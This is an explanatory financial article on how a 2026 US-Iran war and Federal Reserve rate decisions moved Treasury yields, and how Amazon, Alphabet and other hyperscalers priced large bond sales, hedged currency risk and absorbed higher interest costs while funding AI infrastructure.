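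Treasury yields moved with news of the war on two consecutive days in late March. On March 25, hopes for a settlement grew and several ships bound for Asia crossed the strait. *Bond Market Update* reported that yields fell that day, even though demand at a $70 billion auction of five-year notes was weak. By the next day, most of the optimism had gone and Brent crude was at $106 a barrel. The two-year yield rose about 9 basis points and the ten-year about 8.

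The evidence from March 31 is clearer because Treasuries reacted immediately to news about the war. Around midday, investors learned that Iran's president was willing to end the war in return for guarantees against further attacks. Treasury prices jumped to their highest of the day, and oil lost its morning gain, according to *Bond Market Update*. The two-year and ten-year yields both ended the day 3 basis points lower.

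Yields also fell on June 11, after President Trump said that the two countries could sign a peace agreement within days. Oil dropped sharply, and the ten-year yield fell about 10 basis points to around 4.47% (Samonte 2026, *US 10Y Yield Edges Higher on Inflation Fears*). The government also reported that day that producer prices were up 6.5% on the year, slightly more than forecasters expected. That alone should have raised yields, although the core figures, which leave out food and energy, were lower than expected. On June 12, doubts about the deal grew and the yield rose to 4.5%.

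These moves are small, mostly 3 to 10 basis points, but they go in the expected direction. They are good evidence that the war was affecting yields, though they don't show how much of the total rise it caused.

### Days when oil rose and yields fell

Oil and yields moved in opposite directions several times in March, usually because investors were worried about the economy. On March 6, WTI rose 12.2%, but the two-year yield fell 4 basis points. The government had just reported that employers cut 92,000 jobs in February, while forecasters had expected a gain of 60,000. A Fed rate cut in July looked possible again, according to *Bond Market Update*.

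On Friday, March 27, oil rose 5.4%, and the two-year Treasury yield closed 6 basis points lower while the thirty-year yield closed 5 higher. Gulf Times reported that the two-year yield climbed to nearly 4.03% and then dropped as low as 3.90% because investors doubted that the Fed would raise rates during an energy crisis. Fears about growth can lower the two-year yield by making a Fed increase less likely, but investors can still have reasons to want a larger premium on a thirty-year bond.

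On the following Monday, March 30, the ten-year yield dropped 10 basis points even though WTI rose 3.4%. According to *US TSYS*, from the market news service MNI, the five-year yield fell 3.7 basis points that morning because the real yield fell 3.8, while breakeven inflation rose slightly. Investors were no less worried about inflation, but they accepted a lower real return, as they tend to do when they expect a weaker economy.

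A rise in the oil price pushes yields up by raising inflation and down by slowing growth. For most of March, the inflation effect was stronger. If the war had caused a deep recession, Treasury yields might have ended up lower, though lenders would probably have wanted larger credit spreads from the hyperscalers.

### The ceasefire and the May high

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, and it lasted, with many violations, until July 8. If the fighting alone had been keeping Treasury yields up, they should have fallen steadily over those three months.

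Treasury yields barely moved at first. The ten-year yield was 4.31% on March 31 and 4.30% on April 10, by which time investors already doubted that the ceasefire would hold, according to MNI. The yield fell as the strait reopened and peace talks improved, closing at 4.24% on April 17, according to CME Group's *10 year t note futures rallied as yields hit multi week lows* (2026). That was its lowest point of the ceasefire's first weeks, but still 28 basis points above the baseline.

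The reopening didn't last. By May 8, American and Iranian forces were exchanging fire in the strait, and the ten-year yield was back at about 4.38%, according to Trading Economics' *US 10Y Bond Yield Hits 12-week Low*. It reached 4.67% on May 19. The thirty-year yield rose to 5.18% that week, the highest since 2007, as investors sold government bonds in the US and other countries, Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global. All of this happened during the ceasefire. Padhraic Garvey, head of rates strategy at the bank ING, told Scheid that investors assumed the strait would stay "stuck", and that inflation expectations would keep rising until it reopened.

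Garvey also predicted that yields would not fall far even if the war ended early, because the war would leave inflation higher. His prediction proved largely correct in June. On June 17, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final peace. WTI fell to about $70, only $3 above its price just before the war. But CME Group found that Treasury yields had mostly stayed within their range, except for the two-year yield, which had recently risen.

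In June, oil was back to about its February price, but Treasury yields were still above their February levels. The earlier rise in oil had already raised consumer prices. Samonte reported that even before the Fed's mid-June meeting, investors expected it to raise its rate once during the year, possibly in October. The meeting was the first led by Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to replace Powell as chair. Warsh said that "inflation is a choice" and that the Fed wanted it back at 2%.

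In the weeks after that meeting, investors reacted to rising oil prices differently than they had in March. The ceasefire collapsed on July 8, and Brent went from about $72 at the start of the month to more than $100 on July 23. Near-term breakeven inflation had fallen after the June meeting, and it rose only slightly when oil jumped, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes. Treasury yields still rose by 25 to 30 basis points, and the increase came from real yields. In March, expensive oil had made investors expect higher inflation and lower real interest rates. In July, they seem to have trusted Warsh to keep inflation down by raising rates. Faster economic growth could also have raised real yields, so the increase may not be entirely due to oil.

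### The Fed's increase and yields since September

The Fed left its rate unchanged through July, though three of the twelve voters at that month's meeting wanted an increase. On September 16 it voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, its first increase since 2023. According to *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026), the Fed was responding to inflation that had been above 2% for nearly six years and had picked up again after the war pushed up energy prices. The Fed's preferred measure of core inflation was 3.3% in July.

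How much of that increase the war caused is debatable. Warsh had pointed out in August that 54% of the 199 items in the Fed's price index had risen by more than 3% in a year, which suggests that inflation extended well beyond oil. Trump's officials thought inflation was already fading, and cited another core measure that had risen at an annual rate of only 1.6% over three months. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reported both arguments. Without the war, inflation would probably still have been above the Fed's target, but the case for raising rates would have been weaker.

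Treasury yields hardly reacted on the day, because futures prices had implied a 93% chance of an increase. By September 30, however, the ten-year yield was 5.29% and the thirty-year 5.64%. They then fell by 35 and 33 basis points in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). The Fed didn't announce that it would hold rates until October 28, so the announcement can't explain most of that fall.

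In November, investors grew more confident that the Fed would raise rates again on December 9, putting the odds at 77% after a strong jobs report (Ehsan, 2026, *Odds of a December Rate Hike Jump to 77%*). By December 1 they considered an increase certain and expected increases totaling 78 basis points by the middle of 2027 (Morningstar, 2026, *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations*). The ten-year yield passed 5% again that day and reached 5.07% on December 2. *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) linked the move above 5% to strong jobs data and a rebound in stocks.

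Investors still expected the Fed to raise rates in December after a jobs report on December 4 showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026) put the remaining 7.4% on a larger increase and none on a hold. The ten-year yield slipped to 5.04% after the jobs report, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

The last column of the table shows how far the ten-year yield was above its close on February 27, in basis points.

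| Date in 2026 | Event | 10-year | 30-year | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Last trading day before the war | 3.96% | 4.63% | 0 |
| March 27 | End of the first month of trading | 4.44% | 4.98% | 48 |
| April 17 | Strait reopening during the ceasefire | 4.24% | | 28 |
| May 19 | 30-year at its highest since 2007 that week | 4.67% | 5.18% | 71 |
| June 12 | Doubts about the peace deal | 4.5% | | 54 |
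| September 16 | Fed raises its rate to 3.75–4% | | | |
| September 30 | Two weeks after the increase | 5.29% | 5.64% | 133 |
| October 30 | Two days after the Fed holds | 4.94% | 5.31% | 98 |
| December 2 | A week before the Fed's next decision | 5.07% | | 111 |
| December 4 | Weak jobs report for November | 5.04% | 5.39% | 108 |

The two-year yield rose even more, to 4.84% in early December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Hits 4.84%, Signaling Markets Have Dropped Rate-Cut Bets* (2026). That was 146 basis points above the baseline. The two-year yield was 58 basis points below the ten-year yield on February 27, but only 21 below on December 1. The Fed's expected rate now explained more of the rise in yields than it had in March.

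Oil prices can't directly explain all of the later rise in yields. On March 26, Brent was at $106 a barrel and the ten-year yield was at 4.40%. By December 2, Brent had fallen about $10, to $95.75 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours*, 2026), but the yield had risen 67 basis points, to 5.07%. Some of that increase was a delayed effect of the war, which raised inflation and then the Fed's rate. Other causes probably contributed, such as the strong economy, and some analysts also blame government deficits and the technology companies' own borrowing.

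## How a technology company's bond is priced

On November 17, 2025, a little over three months before the war, Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds. The ten-year bonds yielded 4.681%. The ten-year Treasury yielded 4.131% at the time, so Amazon's credit spread was the remaining 55 basis points. Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) gives the same breakdown for each of the six maturities.

The spread on a new bond has two parts, the spread at which the company's older bonds already trade and a small extra yield that bankers call the new-issue concession. Companies usually offer the concession because an investor who can buy old Amazon bonds, for example, has little reason to take a large amount of new ones at the same spread.

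Yield at issue = Treasury yield + spread on the company's existing bonds + new-issue concession

The term sheet shows only the sum of the last two. If Amazon's existing ten-year bonds had been trading at 50 basis points, for example, the concession would have been 5. Companies care about the distinction because they can partly control the concession, which depends on how much they try to sell at once and how well they prepare investors for the sale.

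### From first guidance to settlement

A company like Amazon can sell bonds in a single day because most of the legal documents already exist. The November sale used a prospectus from February 2023. The company and its banks start by choosing the maturities, and they sell a separate bond, or "tranche", for each one. In March 2026 Amazon offered 11 tranches in dollars, nine with fixed interest and two with a floating rate tied to SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans backed by Treasuries.

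The banks then tell investors roughly what spread to expect. The table shows this first guidance for Amazon's March sale, listed in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt*, next to the final spreads from November. All spreads are in basis points above Treasuries.

| Maturity | First guidance, March 2026 | Final spread, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 55 | |
| 3 years | 65 | 30 |
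| 5 years | 80 | 40 |
| 7 years | 90 | 47 |
| 10 years | 100 | 55 |
| 20 years | 120 | |
| 30 years | 130 | 75 |
| 40 years | 145 | 85 |
| 50 years | 155 | |

The spreads in the March column are higher than what Amazon ended up paying, because banks start with a generous spread to attract orders. During the day, investors tell the banks how much they want to buy, and sometimes the lowest spread they will accept. If the orders far exceed the amount on sale, the banks cut the spread and see which investors still want to buy. Amazon's banks cut the spread on the 50-year bonds by 25 basis points, to 130, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*. Amazon also borrowed $37 billion, more than the $25 billion to $30 billion it had planned.

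Once the spread is final, the banks add it to the current Treasury yield to get the bond's yield, then set a coupon, usually just below that yield. In November the ten-year coupon was 4.650% and the yield was 4.681%, so investors paid $997.55 for each $1,000 of face value. The US government doesn't sell bonds that run longer than 30 years, so for Amazon's 40-year bonds the banks added the spread to the 30-year Treasury yield.

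Investors paid for the November bonds on November 20, three days after the sale. Amazon's March tranches all mature on a March 13, so investors probably paid for them on March 13, also three days after the sale. The banks keep a fee, which was $84.7 million on the $37 billion, or about 0.23%.

### Amazon's sale in the second week of the war

On Monday, March 9, oil prices rose 30% and the US market for new corporate bonds shut, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Prices steadied overnight in Asia and Europe after President Trump hinted that the war would end soon. At about 7:30 a.m. New York time on Tuesday, Amazon announced that it would borrow in both dollars and euros.

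It was too late in the European day to price the euro bonds, so Amazon sold them on Wednesday, which exposed it to another day of war news. A banker on the deal told IFR that the banks wanted the dollar sale to go first and set the tone. In February, Alphabet had announced its sterling and Swiss franc bonds before its dollar bonds, though it finished selling the dollar ones first.

Amazon raised $37 billion on the first day and €14.5 billion on the second. Together these came to $53.8 billion, the largest corporate bond sale ever, ahead of the phone company Verizon's $49 billion sale in 2013. The Information, a technology news site, reported that week that investors had ordered more than the roughly $50 billion on offer.

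Smith, Mutua and colleagues reported in *Amazon looks to borrow almost US$50 bil through bond sales* that those orders peaked at about $126 billion for the dollar bonds. The final figure was $119 billion, the largest final order book on record, according to MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026). IFR put combined demand for the dollar and euro bonds at $158 billion. If that total includes the final dollar figure, investors ordered about $39 billion of the euro bonds, a little over twice the amount of euro bonds Amazon sold.

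Ten other borrowers joined Amazon in using the opening to sell investment-grade bonds in the US that Tuesday, and the day's total of $66 billion was the highest ever. Companies sold $115 billion over the week, just short of the 2020 record, according to Bloomberg's *From Amazon to Airbnb, US Blue-Chip Bond Sales Flirt With Record* (2026).

The war had therefore made borrowing harder for about a day, at least for strong companies. It may even have helped them in one respect. Robert Tipp of the asset manager PGIM Fixed Income told Smith and colleagues that when all yields rise, investors have another reason to move from government bonds into corporate ones. But Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents Investment Management warned that Amazon's credit was too strong for its bond sale to represent demand for corporate bonds in general.

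Amazon still had to pay more to borrow than the average investment-grade company, according to *Amazon's Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap* (2026), an Advisor Perspectives commentary that attributed the bonds' low price to the amount of debt on offer. The money wasn't all for data centers. IFR noted that Amazon also planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

### The sales of July and August

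Amazon returned on July 7 with a $25 billion sale that investors hadn't expected. To sell its longest bonds, it had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). Orders peaked at $62 billion, but investors withdrew about a third when the banks cut the spread. That left about $41 billion, according to AskFuzz's *Amazon plans $25B US bond sale for AI infrastructure*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

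Investors had just bought a lot of similar debt. In June, the chipmaker Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had each sold $25 billion of bonds (Ma, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, 2026). By late July, the spread on leading hyperscalers' existing bonds had widened to about 78 basis points, from 50 two months earlier (Benzinga, *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech’s $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI*, 2026). Alphabet added to the July selloff by raising its spending plans.

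In August Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds. Its banks started with a spread of about 155 basis points on the longest bonds and concessions of up to 40 basis points, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* (2026). Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* reported that orders peaked at about $115 billion, almost twice what Amazon had attracted for a sale of the same size a month earlier. The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026) took this as a sign that demand had recovered, at least for the strongest companies.

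Alphabet's August coupons show how much more expensive long-term borrowing had become since Amazon's November sale. The coupon figures come from *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*, a notice by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks.

| Maturity | Amazon, November 2025 | Alphabet, August 2026 | Difference, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.900% | 4.625% | 72.5 |
| 5 years | 4.100% | 4.875% | 77.5 |
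| 7 years | 4.350% | 5.200% | 85 |
| 10 years | 4.650% | 5.450% | 80 |
| 30 years | 5.450% | 6.375% | 92.5 |
| 40 years | 5.550% | 6.500% | 95 |

Thirty-year Treasury yields rose less than ten-year yields in 2026, so the spread on very long hyperscaler bonds must have widened more than the spread on shorter ones, unless investors see Alphabet and Amazon differently.

### How much came from Treasuries and how much from the spread

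Both companies sold 40-year bonds, so the increase can be split. The split is exact for November, but the later figures are estimates.

| 40-year bonds | 30-year Treasury yield | Spread, basis points | Yield at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, November 2025 | 4.73% | 85 | 5.58% |
| Amazon, March 2026 | About 4.76% | About 120 | About 5.96% |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | 4.95% to 5.35% | 115 to 155 | About 6.50% |

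The March estimate uses the Treasury yield at the close on March 6, two trading days before the sale. It also assumes the banks cut the spread on the 40-year bonds by 25 basis points, as they did on the 50-year ones. If so, Amazon paid about 38 basis points more than in November, and 35 of those came from the spread.

The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.13% on both dates, even though this sale came in the middle of an oil shock, because yields had fallen in February and the first week of the war only brought them back to their November level. The 30-year Treasury yield had risen 13 basis points since the last close before the war, which is a better estimate of what the war had added to Amazon's base rate by then than the comparison with November.

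The war may also have widened the spread, since investors were nervous and the market had been shut the day before. But the supply of new bonds could have widened it too. Amazon was selling more than twice as many dollar bonds as in November, and Alphabet and Oracle had sold $45 billion between them earlier in the year. The terms of one sale can't show how much each factor contributed.

The first guidance for Alphabet's August bond sets the upper limit on its spread. If Alphabet had paid the full 155 basis points, a yield of 6.50% would imply a Treasury yield of 4.95%. If the banks had removed a concession of 40 basis points, the spread would have been 115 and the Treasury yield 5.35%. Compared with Amazon's November bonds, higher Treasury yields therefore added between 22 and 62 basis points, and the wider spread added between 30 and 70. A cut of 25 basis points from the first guidance,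 like Amazon's in March, would make the two contributions almost equal.

The extra cost of Amazon's July bond sale can only be broken down roughly. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.5% in mid-June, so the base rate was probably 35 to 40 basis points higher than in March. The concession on the longest bonds added about another 20 basis points. Rising Treasury yields were therefore a large part of the extra cost by the summer, unlike in March.

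### Why order coverage is a noisy measure

Order coverage is the amount of bonds investors order divided by the amount the company sells. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, calculated that coverage for hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly 5 times in February to less than 2 in July. Coverage for investment-grade bonds as a whole fell by only about half a point. Ma reported these figures as evidence that investor demand was "plunging".

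The individual sales are less consistent. The first row of the table uses the figure from Hoffman and Laniyan's *US IG Wrap*, which reported roughly $80 billion of initial orders for Amazon's November sale. All amounts are in billions of dollars and cover only the dollar bonds.

| Sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Peak coverage | Final orders | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, November 2025 | 15 | About 80 | 5.3 | | |
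| Amazon, March 2026 | 37 | 126 | 3.4 | 119 | 3.2 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 25 | 62 | 2.5 | 41 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | 25 | 115 | 4.6 | | |

Final orders for Amazon's bonds fell from 3.2 times the amount sold in March to 1.6 times in July. Ma and Benzinga both reported a fall from 3.2 to 2.5, but their March figure matches final orders and their July figure matches peak orders.

Investors also exaggerate their orders. A fund that wants $50 million of a bond and expects to get a quarter of what it orders will ask for $200 million. If every buyer does the same, and together they want exactly as many bonds as the company is selling, coverage will be 4. If they expect to get half of what they order in the next sale, they will ask for only twice what they want, and coverage will fall to 2 even though they want the same amount. A fall in coverage from 5 to 2 can therefore reflect a much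 smaller fall in what investors want to buy.

The orders counted for a bond can also include those of the banks arranging the sale. When Alphabet offered bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in November 2026, the early orders of about $5 billion included some from these banks, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026).

Coverage also depends on the size of the sale. Amazon's coverage in March was below that year's average of about 4.1 times for US investment-grade sales, but its $119 billion of orders would have covered a $25 billion sale 4.8 times. Coverage also rises when a company offers a better yield. In August, Alphabet had to start with a generous concession to attract $115 billion of orders.

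Demand for hyperscaler debt almost certainly weakened between March and July. Investors withdrew a third of their orders for Amazon's bonds when the banks cut the spread, and existing bonds fell in price. The price drop is better evidence than the withdrawn orders, because investors can inflate an order for free but have to pay for the bonds they buy.

### What limits demand

Many funds limit how much they lend to one company, so that a single default can't do too much damage. Suppose a $10 billion fund may hold at most 3% of its money in any one company's debt. It can own up to $300 million of Amazon bonds, and if it already has $280 million, it can buy only $20 million more. Even if its managers like Amazon and the new bonds offer a higher yield, they can't buy more than that without raising the limit or selling some of the older bonds.

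In July, traders were selling older bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle to make room for new ones, Dina (2026) reported in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*. Such sales lower the older bonds' prices, which raises their spreads. The next new bond then has to offer a higher yield even if the concession stays the same.

The limits matter more now because a few companies are borrowing so much. The five hyperscalers sold an average of about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024. They sold $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, or 11% of all US investment-grade bonds sold, up from 6% in 2025 and 2% in 2024. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* reports these figures from the fund manager Vanguard. Some funds also worry about holding too much debt from one industry, so buying Alphabet's bonds can leave them less room for Amazon's.

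The buyers of the longest bonds are a smaller group, mainly life insurers and pension funds. They have promised to make payments decades from now, and a 40-year bond provides income over much the same period. Most other investors don't want to tie up money at a fixed rate for that long. Both kinds of institution were turning to the technology companies' debt by November 2026, according to Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*

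Analysts disagreed about whether investors were running out of room for new debt or losing confidence in the companies. Dina thought they lacked room, and JPMorgan's strategists also blamed the amount of new debt. Slok saw more doubt about the companies. In September he pointed to the price of credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. That price had risen for hyperscalers but not for banks, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

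The comparison with banks suggests that the problem was specific to hyperscalers, but it doesn't prove that they had become less sound. An investor who owns too many hyperscaler bonds may also buy insurance against them, which would raise the price of that insurance even if the companies were as sound as before.

John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that if technology companies expect AI to return 30% or more on their investment, they may not care about paying an extra 50 or 100 basis points to borrow. They would then keep selling bonds and spreads would keep widening, so investors could get a better deal by waiting. Queen said that some bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A were trading at yields typical of BBB debt or even BB, which is below investment grade.

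### Timing, maturities and rate locks

A company can reduce its borrowing costs by choosing a good day to sell bonds, as Amazon did in March, or by making its borrowing more predictable. Alphabet told bond dealers that it planned to sell US debt twice a year, according to Channel Insider, which gives investors time to make room in their portfolios. Bank of America said Amazon's July sale would make it harder to predict how much AI debt was coming.

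Waiting for lower yields is riskier than waiting a few days for calmer markets. Treasury yields reached their highest level of the month on March 27. A company that put off selling a ten-year bond that day and sold it on September 30 instead would have faced a base rate 85 basis points higher.

Companies pay lower interest rates on shorter bonds. In August, Alphabet paid 4.5% on its fixed-rate two-year bonds and 6.5% on its 40-year ones. But the savings on a short bond last only until the company has to replace it. Alphabet borrowed $10 billion of the $25 billion for 20 years or more, and only $8 billion for five years or less.

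A technology company that sells long bonds can't save money by repaying them early and borrowing again if yields fall. Amazon's November bonds allow early repayment, but until the last few months before maturity, Amazon has to pay the present value of the remaining payments, discounted at the Treasury yield plus 5 to 15 basis points. That amount rises as yields fall, which cancels out what Amazon would save on a new bond.

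A company that knows it will borrow soon can fix part of the cost in advance with a rate lock, a contract with a bank based on a Treasury yield. If the yield is above the locked rate when the company sells its bonds, the bank pays the company the difference, and if it is below, the company pays the bank.

Suppose a company had signed a contract with a bank on February 27 to lock in the ten-year Treasury yield at 3.96%, then sold $1 billion of ten-year bonds on March 27, when the yield was 4.44%. The company would pay an extra $4.8 million a year in interest because of the higher yield. The bank would pay the company the present value of that extra interest, about $38 million, which would cancel out the war's effect on its base rate. The company would still pay for any increase in its credit spread, because the contract covers only the Treasury yield.

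Rate locks can also lose money. A company that took one out at the end of January and sold its bonds on February 27 would have had to pay the bank, because the ten-year yield fell 28 basis points in between. Gains or losses on a lock can make a company's true cost of borrowing lower or higher than its coupon, but pricing documents such as Amazon's November term sheet don't list locks.

### Borrowing in other currencies

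Hyperscalers sold bonds in at least eight currencies other than the dollar in 2026. Alphabet began with sterling and Swiss francs in February, as reported in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Some of the sterling bonds were to run for 100 years. No technology company had tried to sell debt that long since the late 1990s, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026).

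After selling euro bonds, Amazon sold bonds in Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, and in September it offered its first sterling bonds, according to The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026).

| Currency | Alphabet, 2026 | Amazon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | €9 billion, May | €14.5 billion, March |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion, February | Four tranches, September |
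| Swiss franc | CHF 3.055 billion, February | Six tranches |
| Canadian dollar | C$8.5 billion, May | Largest corporate bond ever in the currency |
| Yen | May | |
| Australian dollar | A$5.5 billion, August | |
| Hong Kong and Singapore dollars | November | |

Borrowing in a foreign currency can lower a bond's coupon, but it adds exchange-rate risk. Alphabet (2026) listed a coupon of 4.599% on its yen bonds due in 2066, compared with the 6.5% it paid on dollar bonds due the same year. A company that borrows yen to build data centers in the United States has to change them into dollars. It then needs yen again to pay the interest and repay the bond, which will cost more in dollars if the yen rises.

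The company can remove this risk with a currency swap. It gives the yen or euros it has borrowed to a bank in exchange for dollars, pays the bank interest in dollars, and receives what it needs to pay its bondholders. The bank charges for the difference in interest rates between the two currencies:

Hedged dollar cost ≈ foreign bond yield + (dollar swap rate − foreign swap rate) + other hedging costs

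A swap rate is the fixed rate at which banks exchange interest payments in one currency, and it is close to that currency's general level of interest rates. In May, Alphabet sold euro bonds due in 2034 with a 3.625% coupon, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). With invented eight-year swap rates of 2.9% in euros and 4.1% in dollars, the hedged cost would be 3.625% plus the 1.2-point difference between the swap rates, or 4.825%, plus other hedging costs. If a similar dollar bond would have cost 4.9%, Alphabet would have saved at most 0.075 percentage points, even though the euro coupon was about 1.3 points lower.

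Once a company has hedged, low interest rates abroad don't make its borrowing cheaper. It saves money only if foreign investors accept a spread that is smaller by more than the cost of the swap. Amazon's banks first offered about 110 basis points above UK government bonds for its 19-year sterling debt. That was 10 basis points less than the first guidance on its 20-year dollar bonds in March, and dollar spreads had probably widened since then.

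A company with customers abroad may not need to hedge everything. Amazon can pay interest on its euro bonds with euros it earns in Europe, for example, though it then has fewer euros to change into dollars.

Alphabet probably sold bonds in Australia to reach new lenders rather than to get a lower coupon. The ten-year Australian bonds pay 6.25%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), while its ten-year US dollar bonds from the same month pay 5.45%. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights told Smith and colleagues in March that hyperscalers needed to reach every group of investors they could, in every maturity and currency. Borrowing in Sydney or Tokyo lets Alphabet sell fewer bonds to American funds that are close to their limits, which can reduce the concession on its next US dollar bond.

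## What higher rates cost and whether they slowed AI spending

A company can estimate what a rise in yields costs it with a single multiplication:

Extra interest per year = new debt × rise in yield

If the hyperscalers borrow $100 billion at a yield 50 basis points higher, they pay an extra $500 million a year in interest. That is only about 0.08% of the $630 billion that four of them planned to spend in 2026.

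Even a high estimate of the added interest for the whole year is small. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle sold about $229 billion of bonds in 2026, and on December 4 the ten-year Treasury yield was 108 basis points above its prewar level. Paying 108 basis points more on every bond would have raised their yearly interest by about $2.5 billion. Higher Treasury yields cost them much less than that, because they sold many of the bonds before yields had risen that far. The war caused only part of the rise in yields.

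The extra cost builds up over time. A company that borrowed $50 billion a year for four years, at rates 1 percentage point higher than it would otherwise have paid, would owe an extra $500 million in interest in the first year and $2 billion in the fourth.

### Amazon's interest bill

Amazon borrowed more than any other hyperscaler in 2026, so its accounts are a good place to look for the effect of higher rates. Amazon (2026) reported the following for the second quarter, in millions of dollars. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

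| Amazon, April to June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 19,171 | 27,461 |
| Interest expense | 516 | 1,314 |
| Interest income | 1,085 | 1,295 |
| Interest expense as a share of operating income | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Interest income minus interest expense | 569 | −19 |

Amazon's interest expense rose by $798 million, or 155%. Its operating income, the profit from running the business before interest and tax, rose by about ten times that amount. Amazon could easily pay its lenders, though it no longer earned more interest than it paid.

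Most of the increase in Amazon's interest expense came from having more debt. Its long-term debt nearly doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. It raised $67 billion of long-term debt in that time, and an extra 50 basis points on all of it would come to $84 million a quarter, about a tenth of the increase. The war probably cost Amazon less than that, because it had raised $53 billion by the end of March, nearly all of it in the second week of the war, when 30-year Treasury yields were only 13 basis points above their pre-war level. An extra 13 basis points on the full $67 billion would be $22 million a quarter, or less than 0.1% of operating income.

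A company's reported interest expense can be lower than the interest it pays, because accounting rules let it add interest paid during construction to the recorded cost of the building. It deducts that interest from its profits later, as depreciation. Amazon treats some of its interest this way, so it paid lenders more than the $1.3 billion it reported as interest expense.

Higher rates also raise Amazon's interest income. It held $123 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June. If all of it earned short-term market rates, the Fed's quarter-point increase in September would add about $300 million a year to that income. Most of Amazon's bonds have fixed coupons, so a rise in short-term rates can increase its interest income before it adds much to its interest expense.

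### Why rates matter more for buildings than for chips

The interest bill doesn't tell a company whether a new data center is still worth building. For that, managers need to know what the data center costs per year of use. One way to work this out is to suppose that the company borrows the full price and repays it in equal yearly installments, like a mortgage, over the life of the asset:

Yearly payment = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

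Here *P* is the amount borrowed, *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years the asset lasts. The table gives the payments on $1 billion.

| Life of the asset | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 6% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $231.0 million | $237.4 million | 2.8% |
| 6 years | $197.0 million | $203.4 million | 3.2% |
| 30 years | $65.1 million | $72.6 million | About 12% |
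| 40 years | $58.3 million | $66.5 million | 14% |

An extra percentage point of interest hardly changes the yearly cost of an asset that lasts five years, because most of each payment goes to repaying the loan itself. A company that borrows $1 billion at 5% and repays it over five years pays $1,155 million in total, of which $155 million is interest. If it repays the same loan over 30 years, it pays about $1,950 million, and almost half of that is interest.

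Hyperscalers spend most of their money on equipment with short lives. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, according to a company breakdown quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet generally expects to use that equipment for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years.

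Suppose Alphabet spends $1 billion in those proportions and the data center part lasts 30 years. At 5% interest, the yearly payment is about $151 million. At 6%, it is about $158 million, or 4.5% more. A half-point rise, roughly what happened in March, would add 2.2% to the payment.

Companies deciding whether to buy AI chips in 2026 had much more reason to worry about how soon the chips would become obsolete than about interest rates. If Alphabet had to replace its servers after five years instead of six, their yearly cost would rise by 17% even if interest rates stayed at 5%.

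Hyperscalers don't really match each loan to an asset in this way, and they buy some of their chips with 30-year bonds. If a company reinvests the chips' earnings in new chips instead of setting money aside to repay the debt, the original interest rate applies to the new chips too, which is a disadvantage if the company borrowed when rates were high.

### Share prices and the fall of late March

Higher interest rates can also hurt a company by lowering its share price. Investors value a share by estimating the company's future profits and discounting them to the present. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 8.5% lowers the present value of $100 due next year by only about 0.5%, from $92.59 to $92.17. It lowers the value of $100 due in 20 years by about 9%, from $21.45 to $19.56. Companies that expect to earn most of their AI profits far in the future should therefore lose more value when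 rates rise.

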